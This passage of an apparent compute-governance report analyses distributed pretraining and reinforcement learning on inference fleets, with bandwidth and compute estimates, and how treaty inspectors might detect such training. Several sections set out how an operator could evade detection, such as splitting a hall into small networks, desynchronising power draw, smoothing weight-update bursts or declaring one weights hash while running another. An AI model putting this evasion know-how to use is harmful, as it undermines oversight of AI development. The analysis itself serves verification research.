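The table compares ordinary training with eight decoupled learners. The scores are averages over seven text and seven image benchmarks. The larger models were trained on more tokens.

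| Parameters | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

With decoupled learners, text scores were nearly the same as with ordinary training, but image scores were slightly lower at every model size. Doubling the number of learners to 16 left the smallest model's text score unchanged but lowered its image score by four points. After longer training, on 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on both kinds of task with eight learners than with ordinary training.

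Douillard, Rush and colleagues also acknowledge a contrary result from 2025, in which Acker and colleagues found that their own version of DiLoCo performed worse than ordinary training. The method evidently depends on careful tuning. Too much compression also harms the results. Sending four bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's error on unseen data by 0.09 per cent, while sending two bits raised it by 32 per cent.

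### A trillion parameters over the existing links

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters occupies 2 TB. Sending it takes 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 Gbit/s. A full ring exchange takes twice as long because it needs two passes.

Whether that is too slow depends on the interval between synchronisations. If each training step takes ten seconds, learners that synchronise every 500 steps have 5,000 seconds between synchronisations. The table assumes that each learner has one replica.

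| Link per replica | One copy | Full exchange | Exchange as share of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 Gbit/s | 18 s | 36 s | 0.7% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 s | 320 s | 6% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16,000 s | 32,000 s | 640% |

Ordinary training needs an exchange every ten seconds, so even the 900 Gbit/s link would make it at least 3.6 times slower. With 500 steps between exchanges, a 100 Gbit/s link is fast enough, but a 1 Gbit/s link is too slow because each exchange would take 8,000 seconds even if the learners sent four bits per number.

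The owner of the hall could synchronise much more often than every 500 steps. On the 24-fragment schedule, each rack would send one 83 GB fragment per step and receive one back. That requires about 67 Gbit/s in each direction, less than a tenth of the frontend capacity reliably available to each rack. The lack of a backend would therefore do little to stop the owner from training a model of this size, as long as each replica fitted in a rack.

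Learners don't have to be in the same hall, or even on the dedicated fibre that joins some large sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. Douillard, Rush and colleagues concede that this comparison favours the new method, because a company planning a conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. They report the speed of this run but not how good the model was.

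### When a replica outgrows the rack

Training needs much more memory than inference. A common estimate is 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Storing some of these numbers less precisely can reduce the total to about eight bytes.

The trillion-parameter model would therefore need 8 to 16 TB. A 72-chip rack has about 13.5 TB of fast memory, so the model fits at eight bytes per parameter but not at 16. The rack also needs room for activations. An operator slightly short of memory could move some data to the host servers' ordinary memory when the chips weren't using it.

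That would not be enough for a much larger model. One with 60 trillion parameters would need 480 to 960 TB of memory, or roughly 36 to 71 racks. Traffic within the replica would then have to cross between racks constantly. Synchronising the learners less often would not reduce this traffic, because it consists of activations that the next part of the model requires immediately.

The bandwidth needed between racks depends on how the operator divides the model. If each rack holds whole layers, data for every token moves from rack to rack in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Lucid Computing's figures for a model of this size, spread over 36 to 71 racks, imply about 220 to 440 Gbit/s per rack. The frontend could carry that on average, though bursts and delays would leave some chips waiting. Spreading each layer's experts over many racks would be much harder, because expert traffic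 as heavy as in DeepSeek's training run could need nearly five times the frontend's bandwidth.

The frontend-only hall is thus best suited to models whose training state fits in one rack. To train a much larger model, a company would have to split it awkwardly or install faster links.

### What Covenant-72B demonstrated

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over ordinary internet connections, at least up to March 2026, which produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed computing power, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and at least 70 took part at some point. Anyone could join, and a blockchain-based system scored the contributions and rewarded useful ones.

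The run used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each participant took 30 steps alone and then sent only the largest changes to its weights. It kept 64 numbers from each block of 4,096, with two bits for each number's value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. A full block at 32 bits per number would have taken 131,072 bits, so the data shrank 146-fold. The reduction is 73-fold compared with the 16-bit numbers used in the examples above.

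Two-bit values failed with Decoupled DiLoCo but worked here, probably because of error feedback. Each participant stored what it had left out of an update and added it to later ones, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time training. Lidin and colleagues give each participant's connection limits as 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but these don't fit the other figures. Each compressed update is about 2 GB, so uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take over two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbit/s would take ten. The reported time is much closer to what the limits would give if they were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster. The connections may therefore have been faster than typical home or office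 ones, though still far slower than links inside a data centre.

The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on five of the other six tests. Its MMLU score was only 62.5 before a short final phase of training on selected, higher-quality data, so its lead on that test came from that phase. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links, though it does show that such links did not ruin the model.

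Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, this gives 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is about 80 times as large. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest training runs conducted over the internet at up to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and said that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times more. That implies roughly 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, or 1,250 times the Covenant-72B estimate. Newer models may have used more.

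The compression method would also need changes in a large fleet. Each of Covenant's participants downloaded every other participant's update, so the traffic for each one grows with the number of participants, whereas in a ring it hardly grows. For a trillion-parameter model, each compressed update would be 27 GB, so each of 910 learners would download about 25 TB per round. In an uncompressed ring exchange, each would send only 4 TB. The method saves bandwidth with 20 learners, but beyond about 150 it would need an intermediate stage to combine the updates first.

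### The cost of many learners

The hall's 910 racks raise a more basic difficulty. Learners that train separately drift in different directions, and averaging them loses some of their progress. Epoch AI uses a measurement of this loss from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo performs at different sizes. In that study, going from one learner to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5.

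That seems to contradict the nearly equal text scores that Douillard, Rush and colleagues report with eight learners, but benchmark scores are too coarse to settle the matter. When they trained their smallest model in the ordinary way on ten times as many tokens, its text score rose by 6.7 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as many tokens would add only 1.2 points, little more than some of the differences in their results table.

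If every eightfold increase in learners costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty is:

extra computation = 1.5<sup>log₈(number of learners)</sup>

Epoch AI uses this reasoning to suggest that 10,000 learners would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster. The table shows the same reasoning applied to the hall of 65,536 chips. The calculation is for a training run that would take 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one cluster, assuming each chip sustains 40 per cent of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

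| Learners | Extra computation | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 130 days |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 200 days |
| 32 | 2.0 times | 260 days |
| 910 | 3.8 times | 500 days |

The last row is very uncertain. The Decoupled DiLoCo experiments stopped at 16 learners and Covenant-72B at 20, so a run with 910 would be far beyond what either team tested. The penalty may be smaller than the formula's estimate, since DiLoCo has tended to catch up with ordinary training as models grow, and a trillion-parameter model is over 100 times the size of the largest model in the table of benchmark scores. The penalty could also be larger, because splitting each batch of text among 910 learners leaves each with very little per step.

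Even a 500-day run would be possible, but a company would rarely choose it. It would occupy the chips nearly four times as long as a normal run, and competitors would release better models in the meantime. A government or company with no other way to train might still accept the delay.

### Adding a backend to a finished hall

The owner could avoid most of this penalty by installing the missing network. By the earlier estimates, a non-blocking backend for the hall needs 5,120 switches, 196,608 links and up to 393,216 transceivers, and costs at least $410 million. At the price per rack implied by Epoch's 23-site design, the hall's racks cost about $2.7 billion. The backend would add at least 15 per cent to that cost, which a company able to buy the racks could probably afford.

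Whether the servers still have their usual backend network cards matters more than the price of the switches. If they do, technicians would only have to connect the cards. If the owner bought the racks without cards, technicians would have to open all 16,384 servers and install 65,536 cards, provided the servers had slots for them. The building also needs space, power and cooling for the switches, and routes for the fibre.

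If laying and testing each link took ten minutes, 100 people working 40 hours a week could finish the cabling in about eight weeks. They could work on a few racks at a time while the rest of the hall kept serving customers. Delivery could take longer than installation, since the owner would have to wait for hundreds of thousands of transceivers unless it already had them in stock or could divert them from another site.

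The owner could also combine the two routes by dividing the hall into 32 blocks of 2,048 chips, or about 28 racks each, and giving every block its own non-blocking network with 96 switches. That would take 3,072 switches, 40 per cent fewer than a backend for the whole hall. Chips in a block would train together in the ordinary way, and the blocks would synchronise over the existing frontend as 32 learners. By the formula above, the run would take about 260 days instead of 500. Each block would have about 380 TB of memory, enough for a model of 24 to 48 trillion parameters.

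This arrangement would be harder to recognise than a hall-wide backend, because an inspector would see many medium-sized networks with no fast links between them. There would still be thousands of switches and over 100,000 links that an inspector could find. Low-communication training on the existing wiring would add no equipment, so an inspector who had already confirmed that the backend was missing would learn nothing by checking again.

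Unsynchronised learners might also weaken the evidence from power draw, which depends on the chips' power use rising and falling together. If 910 racks each trained at their own pace, their combined power swing would be about 30 times that of one rack instead of 910 times. A meter on a single rack would still record that rack's full swing.

### Who can gather the chips

Epoch AI argues that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train with ordinary methods and a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. Synchronising less often, compressing the updates and overlapping communication with computing could together make much larger runs practical. Epoch expects that some of these techniques will not work at scale or in combination, but considers bandwidth a lesser obstacle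 than assembling enough chips.

Internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the largest centralised runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether that is likely, Epoch looks at how much computing power past volunteer and commercial networks attracted:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. In 100 days, that would allow a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, similar to those behind GPT-4 and its contemporaries.
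- The equipment in the Bitcoin network is worth about $30 billion. The same sum would buy an AI site of about 1 GW, which could train a model with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

Epoch concludes from these comparisons that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation. It expects this to allow growth to continue at the present rate for three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so growth might have to slow sooner than Epoch suggests.

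The starting point may also be lower than Epoch estimated. Epoch put the throughput of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, about 300 times less than a leading data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The roughly 6,200 rounds that Lidin and colleagues report would have taken about three months, which implies an average closer to 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Both corrections strengthen Epoch's conclusion that internet networks won't reach the frontier this decade.

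The conclusion doesn't apply to a fleet with a single owner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) defines training as "distributed" when one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, and "decentralised" when many contributors pool their chips with no central coordinator. The methods are largely the same, but Epoch's limit comes from the difficulty of recruiting contributors, which only decentralised training faces. The owner of the 65,536-chip hall has already bought the chips, and at the rate assumed above they would deliver more than 20 times Folding@home's peak. A large company has many such halls, controls the software, trusts its own machines and has much faster links than a volunteer.

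A fleet owner also has to give up the customers its chips would otherwise serve. Training on spare capacity reduces this loss, and Google DeepMind has this use in mind for the new method, which Douillard writes can tap "any unused compute wherever it sits". Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the idea with a 2-billion-parameter model, varying the number of learners to imitate a fleet that has more free chips at night. They started with four learners and at times raised the number to 16. The extra learners were available for half of the computation. The run took 62 per cent as long as one with four learners throughout, and benchmark scores were similar.

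That is the best possible result, because half the work at normal speed takes 50 per cent of the original time and the other half at four times the speed takes 12.5 per cent. The times for smaller increases match perfect efficiency just as closely, so the times look more like calculations than measurements of a working system. The quality results are more informative because they come from models the team trained.

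Before rejoining the run, a rack returning from inference work would need an up-to-date copy of the model and the optimiser's data, which together are about three times the size of the model alone. For the trillion-parameter model, that is 6 TB, which would transfer in under a minute at 900 Gbit/s. The other learners would continue training during the transfer. If user demand suddenly rose, the owner could move racks back to inference, and the run would slow down but not stop.

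Companies that can afford a dedicated cluster will probably still prefer one for their largest models. Data Center Richness, a trade newsletter, expects methods like Decoupled DiLoCo to supplement such clusters but not replace them. Epoch AI likewise thinks frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet when they can build more efficient data centres. Both judgements are about companies that are free to build either, so they are less reassuring about an owner who is banned from having training clusters but may keep an inference fleet.

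Rules that rely on finding large clusters face the same problem. Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds, though less efficiently than a single cluster.

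## Reinforcement learning on inference fleets

After pretraining a model, a company usually improves it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving maths problems or fixing a program, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can occupy most of the chips in a run. An inference fleet whose slow links make it awkward for pretraining can therefore still do most of the work of reinforcement learning.

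### One step of a run

Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe a run that improved a model with 106 billion parameters. It used 60 servers with eight H200 chips each. Each step had four stages:

1. Forty-four inference servers generated attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems.
2. Graders scored the attempts. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against tests.
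3. The other 16 servers, which made up the trainer, compared each score with the average for the same problem and updated the weights to make above-average attempts more likely.
4. The trainer sent the new weights to the inference servers.

A step took about 25 minutes. The inference servers kept generating with slightly old weights instead of waiting for the trainer, and switched to the new weights as soon as those arrived, even halfway through an attempt. Without these mid-attempt switches, steps took more than twice as long.

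Of these stages, only the weight update needs a fast backend. The trainer's chips exchange gradients as in pretraining, and Senghaas and colleagues chose 400 Gbit/s links because slow all-reduces hold up training. Their inference servers worked independently, and output grew in proportion to the number of servers. A model too big for one server would still need fast links inside each pod, as it does when serving users. The attempts are small. Even if all 4,096 attempts in a step reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, they would total about 540 MB at two bytes per token, or 0.36 MB/s for the whole run.

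Even the trainer can be spread out, at least for small models. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) adapted DiLoCo to reinforcement learning and matched DiLoCo's results on four models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each trainer sent 1.77 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB.

### How much of the work is generation

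In the INTELLECT-3 run, 73 per cent of the chips generated attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports using about 4.5 times as much computing power for generation as for training, or 82 per cent of the total. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, showing that generation took 87 per cent of each step. A better generation system cut generation time by a third, but generation would still have taken about 82 per cent of the shorter step.

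Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share to rise. One reason is that developers discard problems the model always solves or always fails, because attempts with identical scores provide no training signal. The servers then have to generate more attempts to fill each batch.

### Runs spread over distant sites

The inference servers can be far from the trainer. For INTELLECT-2, contributors around the world generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters, while a central cluster trained it. Sending 62 GB of new weights to all of them took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. Each training step took about 22 minutes, so the transfers overlapped with other work and the trainer was rarely idle. The run is better evidence that such training is possible than that it is worthwhile, because it raised the starting model's scores only from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 edition of a maths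 competition and from 64.8 to 64.9 on the 2025 edition.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more convincing case. Cursor, which makes programming software, started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and used the result in its product. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. The clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer, because it uploaded the weight changes to ordinary cloud storage after every step and each cluster downloaded them. The model's score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3, though additional pretraining on code also contributed.

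Developers with all their hardware at one site can use much faster links. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports sending terabyte-scale weights across thousands of GPUs in about two seconds. *Laminar* (2025) also relies on fast links, because sending weights through a storage system over an ordinary network adds 10 to 20 seconds to each update. That delay matters when steps are short, but 20 seconds is only about 1.3 per cent of a 25-minute step.

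### How old the weights can get

When links are slow, the inference servers run older weights. Their attempts then come from an earlier version of the model, so training on them is less reliable.

In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four steps did no harm. Senghaas and colleagues discarded any attempt that spanned more than eight versions of the weights, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite eight steps as the recommended maximum. At 25 minutes per step, an eight-step limit allows a delay of 3 hours and 20 minutes. Jiang and colleagues needed 87.5 minutes to send a full trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions. Those weights would be about three and a half steps old on arrival, which leaves time to generate attempts before the eight-step limit.

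Eight steps is a rule of thumb, and the limit depends on how the developer trains. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every method tested on an 8-billion-parameter model when the trainer made 16 updates from each batch of attempts instead of four. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) links the limit to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In its experiments, the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between synchronisations. A company that sent weights half as often would have to roughly halve its learning rate, and would probably make slower progress. If it set the rate too high, scores could improve for a long time and then collapse.

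Song and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and did not correct for old attempts. Doing so might extend the limit considerably. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to updates that push the model further away from poor answers it has already become unlikely to give, and finds that very old attempts still contain useful information.

### A terabyte an hour

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so that its weights take up 1 TB. If the trainer sends all of them to every inference pod once an hour, the average rate is:

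1,000,000 MB / 3,600 seconds ≈ 280 MB/s per pod

This rate is about 200 times the 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for the text traffic of a 72-chip pod. It is also about 1/1,400 of what a replica of the same model would send during pretraining, with 16-bit gradients and ten-second steps. A rack in the frontend-only hall has 900 Gbit/s available, so it could receive the whole terabyte in nine seconds.

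The trainer can avoid sending most of the weights. Updates in reinforcement learning are tiny, and a weight stored at 16 bits changes only if one update, or several added together, exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of stored weights stayed the same from one step to the next, and over 98 per cent did so over eight steps. By sending only the changed values, they cut the transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB without losing any information. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold reduction, and Cursor's updates for its trillion-parameter model came to "a handful of gigabytes".

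The table applies these savings to the 1 TB model. The 20 GB update assumes that the changes take up 2 per cent of the full weights, and the 5 GB update is closer to Cursor's experience.

| Sent to each pod | Interval | Average, MB/s | Multiple of text traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 1 TB | 1 hour | 280 | 200 |
| All weights, 1 TB | 3 hours | 93 | 65 |
| All weights, 1 TB | 1 day | 12 | 8 |
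| Changes, 20 GB | 1 hour | 5.6 | 4 |
| Changes, 20 GB | 3 hours | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Changes, 5 GB | 1 hour | 1.4 | 1 |

The compressed figures are less certain for 8-bit weights than for 16-bit ones. Miahi and Belilovsky expect coarser rounding to hide more of the changes, but their main tests used 16 bits. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested their method with 8-bit generation.

Some training methods also produce heavy traffic from the inference servers to the trainer. Cursor's inference servers return a list of the experts that handled each token, so that the trainer can use the same ones. For a model that picks eight experts in each of 60 layers, that is 480 numbers per token. At one byte each and 10,000 tokens per second per chip, a 72-chip pod would send about 350 MB/s, more than it would receive if the trainer sent the full weights every hour. Outgoing traffic that heavy would be easy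 to notice, but an operator could avoid sending it. Senghaas and colleagues handled mismatches by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the servers and the trainer.

### Where the chips could be

If a run used 65,536 chips in the same proportions as INTELLECT-3, about 48,000 would generate attempts and 17,500 would train the model. Those generating attempts could be in halls without a backend network, in several countries, or in an inference provider's data centres. An observer looking for a training cluster would find one about a quarter the size of the whole run.

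The halls that generate attempts would run the same kind of software as those that serve users. They would exchange no gradients, and their power draw would lack the once-a-second rise and fall of training steps. Their load would probably be as flat as that of batch inference, because training uses attempts at all hours. Senghaas and colleagues kept their servers constantly busy by starting a new group of attempts whenever one finished. Jiang and colleagues also cite a system that generates attempts on idle serving chips, so a single hall could serve customers by day and generate attempts for training at night.

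Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from. Senghaas and colleagues and Cursor both used models that other companies had pretrained. A ban on pretraining would therefore still allow developers to improve existing models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning as an untested weakness of interconnect limits. The effect of such a limit depends heavily on where it is set. A 5 GB update would take 40 seconds under Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s but 11 hours under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 kB/s. In 11 hours, a trainer with 25-minute steps would advance more than 26 steps.

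### Weight updates as a sign of training

A long, regular series of weight loads is evidence of reinforcement learning, but a single load is not, because every inference facility sometimes loads weights, for example when the operator releases a new version, restarts a server or gives a pod a different model. With 25-minute steps and an update after each one, every pod would receive about 58 updates a day for as long as the run lasted. The updates would be similar in size, and each would reach all the pods at nearly the same time. When an operator switches pods between models to follow demand, the loads should come at irregular times and contain whole models.

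An operator could hide the bursts by spreading each update evenly over the time until the next one. An inspector would then have to rely on the total traffic, and the table suggests that compressed updates could roughly double a pod's traffic or increase it fivefold. A smaller increase could come from customers sending more images.

The location of the meter matters even more. In one version of the system that Jiang and colleagues built, the trainer sends a single copy of each update to the remote cluster, where the servers pass it on to each other. A hall with 910 pods would then receive 20 GB of updates an hour from outside, or 5.6 MB/s, alongside about 1,300 MB/s of text. The updates would be less than half a per cent of the traffic at the building's edge but four times the text traffic at the edge of each pod.

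Inspectors would also need to know how often genuine inference services reload their weights. The rate probably differs widely between a company that serves one model and a company that hosts hundreds of customers' fine-tuned versions.

Checking which weights a pod holds would be more reliable than counting bytes. A finished model does not change, so the hash of its weights should stay the same. Contributors to INTELLECT-2 already computed such a hash after each download to detect corrupted files. If inspectors approved each set of weights before loading, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, an operator running reinforcement learning would have to submit a new model dozens of times a day. The operator could still submit one model's hash and run another, so inspectors would have to check some of the pod's outputs by re-running the work that produced them.

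### Should a rule on training count generation?

Kryś and colleagues note that several regulatory frameworks propose thresholds based on the number of operations used in pretraining. Extending such a threshold to reinforcement learning requires deciding whether to count only the trainer's operations or also those used for generation.

Generating attempts may add less computation to reinforcement learning than the number of chips it uses suggests. Kryś and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass. But a server runs a forward pass for every token it generates, while the trainer processes a whole attempt at once. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the trainer uses every attempt once, generation adds only a third to the operations used for training, even if it occupies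 three-quarters of the chips. Generation needs so many chips because memory speed limits it. If the trainer keeps only one attempt in ten, however, generation takes more than three times as many operations as training.

One reason to count generation is that training depends on its output. A rule that excluded it would also encourage developers to shift work to the inference servers, for example by generating many more attempts and training only on the most useful ones. Regulators use computation as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and the proxy is less accurate if it omits work that makes the model more capable.

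Generation changes no weights, and outsiders can hardly distinguish it from serving customers. Counting it as training would bring every large inference fleet under suspicion, and inspectors would have to trace what happened to the outputs. A company might also answer a customer's question today and train on the conversation next month. It is unclear whether the operations that produced the answer should then count, or whether they should count twice if another developer trains on it too. An operation used for generation may also improve a model less than one used for pretraining, so adding the two kinds together could overstate the model's capabilities.

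A developer that reports to its own regulator knows how many attempts it generated for training, so a reporting rule could include them with little extra work. But treaty inspectors who distrust the operator would find the trainer's operations much easier to check than the generation, because the trainer is smaller and has a recognisable network. If they counted only the trainer's operations, they would need a lower threshold for reinforcement learning to make up for the generation they left out.
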